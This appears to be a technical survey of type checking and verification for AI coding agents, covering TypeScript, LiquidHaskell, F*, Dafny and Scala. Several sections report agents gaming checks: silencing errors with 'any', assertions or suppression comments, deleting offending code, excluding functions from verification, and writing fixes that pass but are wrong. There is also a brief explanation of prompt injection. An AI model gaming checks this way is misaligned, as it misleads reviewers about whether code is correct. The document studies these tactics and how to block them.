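### When the errors arrive

The team wrote its own simple agent to control when the model received type errors. The agent had the model repeatedly reason, act and observe the result. Telling a model that a checker was available was not enough to make it use one. It worked best to run the checker after every edit and add the result to the conversation as a separate message. The models attended less to the same errors when they were bundled with the confirmation that an edit had succeeded.

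Running the checker once at the end was too late, since the models never went back to fix anything. This casts doubt on an earlier Pyrefly guide, which recommended written instructions to check the project before finishing and, if the model didn't follow them reliably, a script that runs when the agent stops. Frequent checks were useful even when they found nothing, since models were less likely to start re-examining correct work after a message reporting zero errors.

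### Comparisons that change only the feedback

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) come closest to a controlled test in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*. They used Shplait, a small teaching language that can run the same program with or without type checking. They took ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines, such as a parser and a shortest-path algorithm, and made six broken versions of each. Every broken version contained one type error and failed at least five tests. In one, they removed a call that computes the height of a tree, so the program tried to subtract a number from the tree itself.

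An agent then tried to repair each program. In one condition it received only the failed tests. In the other three it received a type error first, with varying amounts of detail, and saw test failures only once its program passed the type check. The table gives the share of programs repaired:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
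| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types, usually without a location | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| The types and where the checker found the conflict | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| The types and all the expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

For the small Qwen model, type errors were clearly more useful than failed tests, and detailed errors were more useful than short ones. A successful repair usually took a single edit, so the errors seem to have helped the model guess the cause correctly rather than guiding it through a series of attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve, but its success rate fell sharply when Krishnamurthi and Flatt replaced all the names in the programs with meaningless two-letter ones. With those names, an error that showed only the conflicting types was less useful than the failed tests.

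The design favours type checking, because every bug was one that a type checker detects. A type checker would not have caught a plus sign in place of a minus sign, for example. The design also limits the paper's most striking result, that 97.9% of the repairs that passed the type check also passed all the tests, because each program had only one bug to begin with. In the TypeScript exercises of Mündler and colleagues, where models wrote whole functions, more than half of Gemma 2 2B's attempts compiled and then failed a test.

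*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) offers weak evidence from practice that types help weaker models more. It examined one company's commits before and after a switch from Claude Opus to a locally run GLM model. With Opus, 41.7% of 48 TypeScript commits and 48.4% of 95 Python commits were fixes, a gap that chance could easily explain. With GLM, the shares were 63.3% for TypeScript and 86.8% for Python. But the two languages were used for different parts of the product, so the gap may come from the kind of work rather than the types.

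### What typed code costs an agent

Comparisons between languages have mostly found similar success rates but different token use. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 programming-contest problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and let the agents run all the tests. Accuracy varied little by language, except that Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. On the same problem, agents writing OCaml used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many output tokens as agents writing Python. The OCaml agents repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile, and sometimes worked out a solution in Python before translating it.

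Python is the only one of the four languages without compulsory type checking, but types don't explain the whole difference, because models have also been trained on far more Python than OCaml. Java is a better comparison with Python, since one large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes of each. For the three open-weight models, Java used 0.85, 1.21 and 1.34 times as many tokens as Python, and the reduction in the first case was not statistically significant. Java programs also need more surrounding text than Python ones, so the effect of types on token use remains uncertain.

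Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, came closer to isolating the effect of type checking by testing the same language with and without a type checker. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a miniature of the Git version-control system 20 times in each of 15 set-ups. Plain Python cost an average of $0.38 per run, and fully annotated Python that had to pass a strict type check cost $0.57. JavaScript cost $0.39 and TypeScript $0.62. All four set-ups passed every test in every run.

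Endoh acknowledges helping to develop Ruby, a dynamically typed language. The larger problem is that this task could hardly have shown a benefit from types, because the programs were only a few hundred lines long and the agent could run the tests and keep working until they passed. A type checker is most useful for code that the tests don't reach, and for changes to a program too large for the agent to read in full. Endoh accepts both points. The experiment does show that types raise the cost of writing a small new program by around half when its tests already cover what matters.

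Some programmers now like types more because they no longer write the annotations by hand. Willison (2026) had resisted types for more than 25 years because they slowed him down, but finds them much more attractive if an agent writes them. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) presents types as a common safety feature for people working with coding agents. These arguments concern human effort, and the agent still uses extra tokens and time.

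Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask and likes strong type systems, reported in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) that adding a type check to an agent's loop made the agent perform worse. The agent first got the program running, ran the type check much later, and then filled its context (the text a model can take into account at once) with attempts to fix the errors. Checking after every edit used even more context. Complicated types caused the most trouble. The models guessed at the meaning of the type definitions in TanStack Router, a TypeScript library, and made changes that didn't help. Ronacher had better results with Go, which has simple types and a compiler that rejects programs with type errors.

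These were informal trials with the models of mid-2025. As in the Pyrefly experiment, a late check was of little use. The results differ for checks after every edit, which in the Pyrefly experiment were associated with fewer steps on Meta's well-typed code. In a later essay, *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher writes that agents do much better with TypeScript, and he uses JavaScript in places where he would once have used Python. He still objects that TypeScript code can often run despite failing its type check, so an agent gets conflicting signals about whether its work is correct. By August 2026, in *Fast and Hard Code*, he considered the choice of language much less important than before, because agents make it much easier to work in an unfamiliar one.

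### How an agent can silence the checker

All of these comparisons assume that code which passes the type check has really been checked. TypeScript has several escape hatches that make an error disappear without changing what the program does. Suppose an agent writes a function that looks up the price of a product:

```
type Product = { name: string; price: number };

function priceOf(products: Product[], name: string): number {
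  const p = products.find(q => q.name === name);
  return p.price;
}
```

If no product has the given name, `find` returns `undefined`, and reading the price of `undefined` stops the program with an error. With strict settings, the checker rejects the last line for this reason. Any of these three replacements gets past it:

```
return (p as any).price;       // the any type
return (p as Product).price;   // a type assertion
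return p!.price;               // a non-null assertion
```

All three fail at run time in the same case as the rejected line, but they switch off different amounts of checking. The type `any` switches off nearly all of it. The checker would also accept `(p as any).prise`, and because the result has type `any` too, the checker would accept it as the number the function is declared to return. `any` values can spread through a program in this way, and each function that receives one is checked less thoroughly.

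A type assertion makes the checker treat a value as having a particular type. The checker would still catch the misspelling `prise`, because `Product` has no such field, but it no longer checks whether `p` might be `undefined`. The checker rejects some assertions between unrelated types, such as treating the text `"7"` as a number, but `"7" as unknown as number` gets around that. A non-null assertion, written with an exclamation mark, is the narrowest of the three because it removes only `null` and `undefined` from the possible values.

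Each can be legitimate, because a programmer may know that the product is always in the list when the checker cannot infer it. But the claim is unchecked, like `sorry` in Lean, and an agent told to clear all errors may make it without evidence that it is true.

Python's `Any` is the same kind of escape hatch. Jia Chen of the Pyrefly team used Lean to study its effect on a small subset of Python, according to bernat.tech. Chen could prove that a program that passes the type check never hits a type error at run time, but only if the language excludes `Any`. Once `Any` is allowed, the best available guarantee is that every such error can be traced to a place where an `Any` value enters checked code. A codebase with few of these places therefore keeps most of its protection, and a reviewer knows where to look for the source of a type error.

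### How often agents do it

Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted ways of bypassing the type checker in pull requests. They filtered about 38,700 requests with text patterns and then a language model, keeping those that changed types in TypeScript code. This left 545 requests by five coding agents and 269 by people. Agents added the `any` type 2.16 times per request on average, nine times as often as people (0.24). Agents also used more type assertions and non-null assertions.

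The study does not adjust for the size of the requests, so if agents submitted larger changes, some of the ninefold difference would reflect more code. Agents used more of every type feature the researchers looked for, including the safe ones. The average agent request contained between 5.5 and 6.7 different advanced features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for the average human request. Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it. The data date from October 2025 or earlier, so the agents studied are now more than a year old.

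In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to clear 633 type errors from two old JavaScript repositories without changing how the programs behaved. The repositories belonged to a facility-management platform and held about 81,000 lines in all. The agents finished in 20 minutes for $25, where an experienced developer had needed a full working day. But they also inserted 409 suppressions, which tell the checker to ignore an error. The paper classes 383 of these as necessary and 26 as avoidable. Most of the original problems were probably still in the code, even though the checker correctly reported zero errors.

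### Do reviewers accept these requests more readily?

Lee and colleagues also report that maintainers accepted agents' requests 1.8 times as often as people's, and they suggest that projects may be accumulating hidden problems as a result. The ratio comes from acceptance rates of 45.8% and 25.3%. The rejection rates point the other way:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided | Accepted, of those decided |
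|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 45.8% | 42.6% | 11.6% | 52% |
| People | 25.3% | 2.6% | 72.1% | 91% |

Maintainers had not yet decided on most of the human requests, and the figure of 1.8 in effect counts all of those as not accepted. Among the requests they had decided on, they accepted those from people far more often than those from agents. This comparison is also unreliable, because it includes only about 75 human requests and maintainers may decide easy cases first. Depending on how they decide the rest, the final acceptance rate could be from 25% to 97% for people and from 46% to 57% for agents.

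The figures therefore don't show that maintainers prefer agents' code. They also don't show whether maintainers overlook `any`, because the study doesn't compare requests that add it with requests that don't. For type safety, the important finding is that agents added many escape hatches and maintainers accepted nearly half of the agents' requests.

### Forbidding the escape hatches

Lee and colleagues recommend stricter review. A project can also reject most escape hatches automatically, so reviewers don't have to spot them. In TypeScript, this requires both compiler settings and a linter, a tool that searches code for forbidden patterns.

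The compiler's `strict` setting makes it treat `undefined` as a separate type. Without that setting, the compiler would accept the original `priceOf`. The setting also makes the compiler report unannotated variables that would get the type `any`, but it does not stop anyone from writing `any` deliberately. A further setting, `noUncheckedIndexedAccess`, partly addresses the list-lookup problem by adding `undefined` to the type of a lookup such as `xs[7]`, so the program has to handle a missing element before using the result. The program tests for the element at run time rather than proving that the index is valid, and an agent can skip the test by writing `xs[7]!`.

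The linter has to cover the rest. The widely used typescript-eslint package has these rules, among others:

| Rule | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| `no-explicit-any` | Writing the type `any` |
| `no-non-null-assertion` | The exclamation mark in `p!` |
| `consistent-type-assertions`, set to `never` | Type assertions such as `p as Product` |
| `ban-ts-comment` | Comments that switch off the type checker |
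| The `no-unsafe-` family | Using a value of type `any`, wherever it came from |

In TypeScript, the type `any` can enter a program without appearing in its text. For example, the built-in function `JSON.parse`, which reads data from a string, returns `any`. A project can instead give such data the type `unknown`, which also accepts any value but requires the program to test the value before using it. The mypy checker for Python leaves a similar gap, because its `--strict` mode allows an explicit `Any` unless a separate option forbids it.

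Linters also have escape hatches, which are comments that disable a rule for a line or a file. A project can configure ESLint, the program that runs these rules, to ignore such comments. An agent that can edit the configuration could also weaken the rules, so the final check should use a copy that the agent can't change. An old codebase may contain thousands of violations, and sending them all to an agent would distract it, as the Pyrefly team saw. It is more practical to count them and reject any change that raises the count. BeyondIT, a programming blog, counted violations with three one-line text searches after each of three agents had done five tasks.

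These rules limit how an agent can satisfy the checker, but they don't ensure that it fixes the problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents errors from a tool that checks a project's architecture rules. The feedback raised the repair rate by 43 to 48 percentage points when the repaired code also had to compile. But agents often removed a violation by deleting the offending code, which a simple success measure counts as a repair.

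In `priceOf`, an agent could comply with every setting and rule above by changing the last line to this:

```
return p?.price ?? 0;
```

This returns the product's price, or zero if the product doesn't exist. The function no longer crashes, but when someone misspells a product's name, a shop that uses it charges nothing. A better repair changes the return type to `number | undefined`, which forces every caller to handle a missing product. The checker accepts both repairs because zero is a valid number.

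## Refinement types written by a model for Haskell libraries

The refinement type `{v : number | v > 0}` excludes zero, so a shop whose prices are always positive could use it to rule out the repair that gave missing products a price of zero. TypeScript has no such types. LiquidHaskell adds them to Haskell, a functional programming language, and checks them with an SMT solver. Programmers write these types in specially marked comments that the ordinary Haskell compiler ignores, so they don't change how the program runs.

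The obstacle to using refinement types has been the work of writing them. Each function needs a type precise enough for the checker to verify both the function and the code that calls it, and annotating a package has taken experts days or weeks. A language model can now write many of these types, and LiquidHaskell checks each one.

### An average that cannot divide by zero

The usual way to average a list is to divide its sum by its length. In plain Haskell this stops with a divide-by-zero exception on an empty list, as UCSD Progsys' *Programming with Refinement Types* demonstrates. (Progsys is the programming systems group at the University of California, San Diego.) In the group's LiquidHaskell tutorial, *Boolean Measures* prevents the exception by first giving division a stricter type:

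```
NonZero = {v : Int | v ≠ 0}
divide  : Int → NonZero → Int

average xs = divide (sum xs) (size xs)
```

LiquidHaskell now rejects `average`, because `size xs` may be zero. The tutorial's remedy is to accept only non-empty lists. It defines a function `notEmpty`, which is false for the empty list and true for any list made by adding an element to the front of another, and makes it available for use in conditions. The types then become:

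```
size    : (xs : List a) → {v : Int | v ≥ 0 and (notEmpty xs ⇒ v > 0)}
average : {xs : List Int | notEmpty xs} → Int
```

The arrow `⇒` means "implies". To check the body of `average`, LiquidHaskell combines the condition on `xs` with the condition on the result of `size`, here called `n`:

```
for every list xs and integer n:
  if    notEmpty xs
  and   n ≥ 0
  and   (notEmpty xs ⇒ n > 0)
  then  n ≠ 0
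```

Because `notEmpty xs` is true, the third line makes `n` greater than 0. A counterexample would need `n` to be 0, so the solver finds none and LiquidHaskell accepts the function.

Callers must now show that their lists are not empty. Here are two:

```
midpoint x y = average [x, y]
meanPrice xs = average (filter positive xs)
```

The list `[x, y]` is `x` added to the front of another list, so `notEmpty` is true of it by definition. The obligation for `midpoint` is "if `notEmpty v`, then `notEmpty v`", which the solver accepts. In `meanPrice`, `filter` may remove every price, and its type doesn't guarantee that any remain. The obligation is therefore that `notEmpty v` holds for an arbitrary list `v`. The solver finds a counterexample, so LiquidHaskell rejects the call. Testing for an empty list first fixes this, as the bounds test did for `get`.

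Finding the right types is harder than reading them. One of the tutorial's exercises removes `v ≥ 0` from the type of `size`. The weaker type is still true, but LiquidHaskell rejects it. The function adds 1 to the size of the rest of the list, and the weaker type doesn't constrain that size when the rest is empty. The solver therefore can't rule out a size of −1, which would make the total 0. Whoever writes the type, person or model, has to notice that the stronger type is easier to prove.

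### A logic the solver can always decide

Jhala and Vazou build conditions from linear arithmetic, equality, uninterpreted functions, and connectives such as "and" and "not". Linear arithmetic allows a program's variables to be added, compared, and multiplied by constants. For an uninterpreted function, such as `notEmpty`, the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It never runs the function, and all other facts about it come from the types. These restrictions make every obligation decidable.

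The "for every" at the start of an obligation causes no difficulty, because the solver only looks for a counterexample. Quantifiers inside a condition, which Dafny and F\* allow, are harder. For example, given the assumption that every price in a list is positive, the solver has to work out which prices to apply it to.

Programmers can often avoid the quantifier by refining the element type. In a list of type `List {v : Int | v > 0}`, every element is positive. The checker verifies that an element is positive when the program adds it to the list, and assumes it is positive when the program takes it out.

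The solver cannot prove some simple properties in Jhala and Vazou's logic. For example, an image with positive width `w` and height `h` has `w × h` pixels, which cannot be zero. The solver cannot prove this because multiplying two variables is not linear, so the checker would reject a function that divides by the number of pixels. Jhala and Vazou note that designers can add other decidable theories, such as sets. A sorting function's type could then require the output to contain the same set of elements as the input, but a function that dropped duplicates would still pass.

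LiquidHaskell can go further by using a function's own definition in a proof. Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Lava*, give an example about list lookup:

```
get xs i = get (x : xs) (i + 1)     whenever 0 ≤ i < len xs
```

This is one of the two equations that define the correct `get`, and LiquidHaskell proves it by expanding the right-hand side once. For harder theorems, the programmer has to write the proof as a Haskell function, so this extra power means losing some automation.

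### What LiquidHaskell assumes

Like Jhala and Vazou's basic system, LiquidHaskell ignores integer overflow. *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) notes that LiquidHaskell treats `Int` as an unbounded integer and the floating-point `Double` as an exact real number. Suppose a program divides by `2 * x + 2`, where `x` is at least 0. The solver proves that the divisor is not zero for mathematical integers. But on a 64-bit machine, when `x` is the largest `Int`, the sum wraps around to zero and the program crashes.

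Rothgang and colleagues reduce reliance on the solver and on LiquidHaskell itself with Lava, a tool that translates checked programs into Rocq, whose kernel then verifies proofs of the same obligations. Lava automatically proved every obligation in eight example programs. The programs' 1,003 lines became 14,677 lines of Rocq, which took about 46 minutes to check. One 67-line program accounted for 29 of those minutes. Lava does not yet support generic functions, and it too treats `Int` as unbounded, so it would not catch the overflow.

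### Inferring types by elimination

LiquidHaskell can find some missing refinements without a language model, using a method called liquid type inference. It starts with a list of candidate conditions, assumes that all of them hold, and discards those that the solver can refute. Take a function that returns the absolute value of a number, an example that Jhala and Vazou use:

```
abs x = if 0 ≤ x then x else 0 − x
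```

Suppose the list contains four candidates for the result `v`:

| Candidate | When `x ≥ 0`, so `v = x` | When `x < 0`, so `v = −x` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `v > 0` | Fails for `x = 0` | Holds | Discarded |
| `v ≥ 0` | Holds | Holds | Kept |
| `v ≥ x` | Holds | Holds | Kept |
| `v ≤ x` | Holds | Fails for `x = −1` | Discarded |

The inferred type guarantees that the result is at least 0 and at least `x`. A program may therefore divide by `abs y + 1`, but not by `abs y`.

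In larger programs, discarding one candidate can invalidate another that depends on it, so the procedure repeats until no more candidates are discarded. It always finishes, because the list is finite and only gets shorter. The surviving candidates form the strongest combination from the list, so if they are too weak to verify the program, no other combination can verify it.

The method can only use conditions from its list of candidates, which often come from other types that programmers have already written. If none of those types contains a condition like `notEmpty xs ⇒ v > 0`, the method cannot produce it.

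Types are also hard to infer for libraries, because the checker infers what a function requires from the places that call it, and the callers of a library's public functions are mostly in other people's programs. There also isn't always one best type to infer. For example, `average` could require a non-empty list, or accept any list and return an optional result. Jhala and Vazou therefore recommend that programmers write the types of public functions and leave the private ones to inference. *Gradual Liquid Type Inference* (2018) identifies the same weakness with library code and adds that failed inference produces obscure error messages.

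*Counterexample-Guided Inference of Modular Specifications* (Hallahan, Jhala and Piskac, 2026) describes a method for inferring specifications without a language model. Its completeness guarantee extends to some infinite sets of possible specifications. A language model has no such guarantee, but it can use function names, comments and similar code from its training data.

### A small model annotates three packages

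*Neurosymbolic Modular Refinement Type Inference* (Sakkas, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) describes LHC, a system that uses a language model to write refinement types for every function in a module or an entire package. LiquidHaskell then checks those types. People had already written the libraries, so the model supplied only the types.

The group assembled a dataset of three Haskell packages in which refinement types enforce properties ranging from the internal rules of data structures to low-level memory safety. Memory safety matters even in Haskell, which normally protects memory. For example, a lookup with an unchecked index in Progsys's workshop crashes the whole Haskell session instead of raising an ordinary error.

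One of the models was StarCoder with 3 billion parameters, which was small even when the paper appeared. Sakkas and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) for this task and carefully chose which context to include with each request, because the right type for one function often depends on others. For example, a reader can infer that the list of numbers passed to `average` must not be empty from the type of `divide`, but not from the list itself.

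With these measures, LHC generated types for up to 94% of the functions in a few hours. Experts had needed several days to several weeks to annotate the packages.

This is a large saving of time, but the experts had finished the job, whereas LHC left at least 6% of functions for someone else, and these may well be the hardest. A central function without a usable type can also delay the verification of everything that calls it. If the public code used to train StarCoder included the experts' annotations, the model may also have learned some of the answers from them.

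### When an accepted type is worth little

Success here means that LiquidHaskell accepted the types, which shows that the code satisfies them but not that they are useful. For example, LiquidHaskell would accept `size : List a → Int`, which adds nothing to the ordinary Haskell type.

Checking a whole package exposes some of these weak types. If `average` is in the same package and divides by the result of `size`, LiquidHaskell cannot verify it with the weak type, and the failure shows that `size` needs a stronger one. But a useless type can also come from demanding too much:

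```
average : {xs : List Int | false} → Int
```

No list meets the condition `false`, so the obligation for the division holds trivially and LiquidHaskell accepts the function. Any call to `average` would fail the check, but in a library there may be no calls until another programmer tries to use it.

The packages that Sakkas and colleagues used allow a stricter test, because experts had already annotated them. A model's type is at least as good as an expert's if it accepts every input that the expert's accepts and guarantees at least as much about the result. LiquidHaskell already makes this comparison when a program passes a function as an argument. An expert's type can also be too weak, but the test would at least catch a model that had made its type easier to verify than the expert's by accepting fewer inputs or guaranteeing less.

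A model's annotations are also easier to judge on working libraries than on new code. If experts have already verified a package, a rejected type is almost certainly the model's mistake, but if a model wrote both the code and the type, either could be wrong. Established libraries can still have bugs. In *From Safety To Termination And Back* (2014), researchers used LiquidHaskell to check more than 10,000 lines of Haskell libraries, and found and fixed a subtle bug in how the widely used `text` library handled Unicode.

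An agent that only has to satisfy the checker could also change the code. Suppose it must make `average` work for every list, and writes this:

```
average xs = divide (sum xs) (size xs + 1)
```

The divisor is now always at least 1, so LiquidHaskell accepts the function for any list, even an empty one. But the function now returns 2 as the average of a list containing only the number 4. To rule out this error, the type would have to relate the result to the sum and the length. The natural way to do that is to multiply the result by the length, but multiplying two variables falls outside linear arithmetic.

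The same gap has appeared in practice with a different kind of checker. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that agents writing security software in Ada/SPARK produced a cryptographic key derivation with a transposition error that passed every proof obligation, because nobody had specified the property it violated.

### Refinement types for Rust and Java

Haskell suits refinement types because its values normally do not change. In most languages, a program can check that a list is not empty and then empty it, so a checker has to track which facts each change invalidates. This is difficult when several parts of the program can access the same data.

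Flux, a refinement type checker for Rust, uses the language's ownership rules to track how a value's refinement changes. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) explains that code with exclusive ownership of a value can change its refinement, for example from length 3 to length 2 for a list. Code that has only borrowed the value must normally preserve its refinement, but a function that changes borrowed data can declare in an `ensures` clause which condition will hold when it returns.

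*Forte* (2026) uses Flux to check a Rust library that tracks sensitivity, which is how much a computation's output can change when its input changes. Flux guarantees only that each individual run of a program satisfies its refinements, but sensitivity compares two runs. The library therefore contains functions marked `#[trusted]`, which makes Flux accept a function's type without checking its body. Each of these types cites a theorem about pairs of runs, proved separately in Verus, another verifier for Rust. A project could likewise reject any `#[trusted]` mark that a coding agent adds without a proof.

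LiquidJava adds liquid types to Java. Alcides Fonseca, who publishes its editor extension, writes that one known difficulty with liquid types is working out exactly which conditions fall within the decidable logic. A model would have the same difficulty, although it can try a condition and check the result.

This work on Flux and LiquidJava examines what the checkers can express and how people use them. It does not measure how often models write code that passes, so the results from Haskell may not carry over. Models are trained on far more Rust and Java than Haskell, which could make the code easier for them to write, but refinement annotations are rare in all three languages.

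### Agents that write F\* programs and proofs

There is more evidence about models writing F\*, which combines refinement and dependent types with written proofs. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) tested a pair of agents that used OpenAI's o3 for planning. One agent outlined the specifications and the proof, and the other turned the outline into F\* code and responded to the verifier's errors. The pair solved two tasks after 7 and 8 calls to the verifier, while an agent without this division of labour had solved neither after 30. Two selected tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that planning the proof first worked better than repeatedly correcting errors.

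Stronger models soon made much larger projects possible. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) recalls that in the spring of 2025 he and a colleague wanted AI to write verified versions of textbook algorithms. They had trained models with reinforcement learning on more than a million lines of F\* and Pulse, F\*'s language for low-level programs, but the models were not good enough. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter of F\*'s official book, dates the change to late 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 working inside coding tools. According to the chapter, agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

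Experts still contribute. *Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that built verified data structures for a standard library and translated unverified code into a formal language while inferring its specification. The human's contribution could be as small as a key invariant, a condition that stays true throughout a computation. The researchers conclude that the method has become useful in practice, but call their report anecdotal. Some of them develop F\*, so they know the language unusually well.

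### Format descriptions that compile to verified parsers

A model can avoid writing proofs if it writes in a small language whose compiler produces verified code. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to parsers, the programs that read incoming data. Mistakes in parsers are a common source of security flaws because attackers control the input. The Linux code that parses the headers of TCP, a basic Internet protocol, contained an out-of-bounds read for nearly 20 years until a patch fixed it in 2019.

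The small language is 3D, which describes the layout of binary data. A tool called EverParse compiles a 3D description into C code, with a proof in F\* that the parser is memory-safe and accepts exactly the data described. In simplified form, the paper's first example describes an optional part of a TCP header:

```
option:
  Kind      one byte { Kind ≤ 2 }
  payload   a type that depends on Kind

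payload when Kind is 2:
  Length      one byte
  MaxSegSize  two bytes
```

`Kind` has a refinement type and the payload has a dependent type. The TCP standard requires `Length` to be 4 for this kind of option, but the example omits that condition. A parser generated from the example would accept a length of 200, and EverParse's proof would still be correct, because 200 matches the description. Adding `{ Length == 4 }` fixes this.

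3DGen's agents write these descriptions from Internet standards, long documents in ordinary English. One GPT-4 agent reads the standard, another writes the 3D code, and a third runs the compiler and the tests and passes on any errors. Microsoft engineers had previously taken 18 months to write about 5,000 lines of 3D for the company's networking software.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the system on 20 protocols. The agents made five attempts at each, with up to 15 corrections per attempt. The tests used real and generated packets that Wireshark, a network analyser, had classified as valid or invalid. The agents produced a description that passed the tests for 9 of the protocols.

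For the other 11, the researchers attributed the failures to disagreements between Wireshark and the standards. For instance, Wireshark accepts GRE packets with a nonzero version number, although the standard requires zero. For IPv6, Wireshark is stricter than the standard because it also checks the packet carried inside. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, the agents had at least one passing description for all 20 protocols. In nine of the 11 relabelled cases, only one description passed, so the result depended on having several attempts. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models would probably need fewer attempts.

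The descriptions that passed were not always equivalent. Because 3D is a small language, an SMT solver can usually determine whether two descriptions accept the same packets and, if not, produce a packet that only one of them accepts. The solver found differences for seven of the eight protocols that had more than one passing description. One description of ARP, which matches network addresses to devices, wrongly included an extra field at the end that accepted any leftover data. It passed because no test packet had leftover data.

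The group made the same comparison with descriptions that EverParse's developers had written by hand for seven of the protocols. It revealed three errors by the developers and two cases in which the agents' description agreed with Wireshark on every test but omitted a condition it should have enforced. The solver can produce a packet on which two descriptions disagree, but someone still has to read the standard to find out whether a parser should accept the packet.

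## Types that limit what generated code is allowed to do

The TypeScript function `priceOf` could return the correct price and also upload the whole product list to a stranger's server. Its type would stay the same, because an ordinary TypeScript type describes a function's arguments and result but not its side effects (what it does to files, networks and other programs while it runs). Haskell's types show whether a function performs input or output, but not which files or servers it uses.

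Side effects matter more when a model writes the code, because people often run such code without reading it and outsiders can influence it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, and a model that reads the text follows them as if they came from the user. A policy that limits side effects need not depend on what a program is for, so someone can write "never send these files anywhere" once and apply it to every program that a model generates.

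### A precondition on every dangerous call

*Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) begins with a function that GitHub Copilot completed in 2023. The function was meant to load a user's public RSA key, but the completed code loaded the private key. As a remedy, the paper adapts proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1997 idea that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof of its safety, which the recipient can check with little computation. In the paper's version, a language model writes both the program and the proof in Dafny.

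Users choose from a list of safety properties, such as "no file path contains `..`", and can reuse their choice across tasks instead of writing a specification for each one. Generated code can reach the file system only through a fixed set of methods for operations such as opening, reading and writing. For each chosen property, the system adds preconditions to these methods, which are conditions that a program must meet to call them, like the bounds on the index of `get`. Each dangerous call then creates a proof obligation, which Dafny checks. If a check fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to five times.

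In the case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that adds a file name to a fixed directory. Without the system, it wrote this Python:

```
def create_full_path(filename):
    base_directory = "/home/user/documents/"
    return os.path.join(base_directory, filename)
```

This works for `example.txt`. But `..` means "the directory above", so the name `../../../etc/passwd` produces a path to the computer's list of user accounts. This weakness is called path traversal.

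For the Dafny version, GPT-4 received five worked examples and the preconditions of `Join`, the method that combines a directory with a file name. Its first attempt passed the verifier. In simplified form, it was:

```
method CreateFullPath(filename) returns (fullPath)
  requires filename is not empty
  requires filename is a valid file name
  requires filename contains no dangerous pattern
  requires filename has a valid length
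{
  fullPath := Join("/home/user/documents/", filename);
}
```

The body does the same as the Python. The protection comes from the new method's `requires` lines, where GPT-4 repeated `Join`'s conditions on the file name. Dafny can then assume those conditions inside the body, which makes the obligations easy to prove. The new method doesn't test the name but leaves that to its callers, just as `average` left its callers to make sure the list wasn't empty. A caller written in Dafny fails verification if it doesn't test the name, but a web server written in another language can call the method without testing it.

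The request used about 3,350 tokens and cost 11 cents. A single task shows that the method can work, but not how often. The comparison with Python is also uneven, because GPT-4 was given the safety conditions only in the Dafny version. Its Python code might also have rejected `..` if the prompt had mentioned it.

In the full design, the system's developers write a list of properties, which a generator turns into preconditions. In the prototype, Kamran and colleagues wrote the preconditions by hand. An error in translating the properties into preconditions would let unsafe code through with a valid proof. Dafny's checking is not decidable in general, so it may fail to prove that a safe call is safe. In that case the user gets no code, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

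A program that satisfies the policy can still cause harm. The rule against `..` doesn't stop a program from overwriting every file in the documents directory. It also wouldn't have caught Copilot's mistake, because the path to the private key contains no `..`. The prototype has a separate property for sensitive files, but someone has to select it. The preconditions also check only the text of a path, so they can't detect a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work on "weird machines", programs that are provably safe to run but have side effects that the specification doesn't describe.

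### Validated input as a type

In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) had models write Scala, a typed language related to Java. They first tried Stainless, which verifies programs in a subset of Scala against conditions stated in the code. The tasks were to compute Fibonacci numbers and factorials, and to test whether one list is part of another. None of the study's six open-weight models, which had 32 to 70 billion parameters, could reliably write Stainless code that compiled, even with two examples in the prompt. The models made syntax errors and used ordinary Scala features that Stainless lacks, such as `println`.

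One factorial program did compile, because the model had marked the function `@library`, which excludes it from verification. The function doesn't reject negative numbers, so `factorial(-1)` calls `factorial(-2)`, and so on until the program crashes. The researchers mainly wanted the verifier to catch invalid inputs like this. Agents now write large verified programs in F\*, so newer models would probably do better with Stainless too.

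The group then turned to ordinary Scala types. TypePilot calls a model three times. The first call writes the program, the second lists its vulnerabilities, and the third rewrites it to remove them with the help of types. For a function that searches for a file by running the `find` command, the result was roughly this:

```
case class Filename(value: String)

Filename.apply(s) =
  if s contains only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens
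  then Some(new Filename(s))
  else None

findFile(name: Filename) = run find with name.value
```

`findFile` takes a `Filename`, so a caller has to convert an ordinary string first. The conversion tests the string's characters at run time. The type checker is meant to ensure that this test has run, without examining the text itself. But the constructor is public, so other code can write `new Filename(s)` with any string and skip the test. Making the constructor private would fix this.

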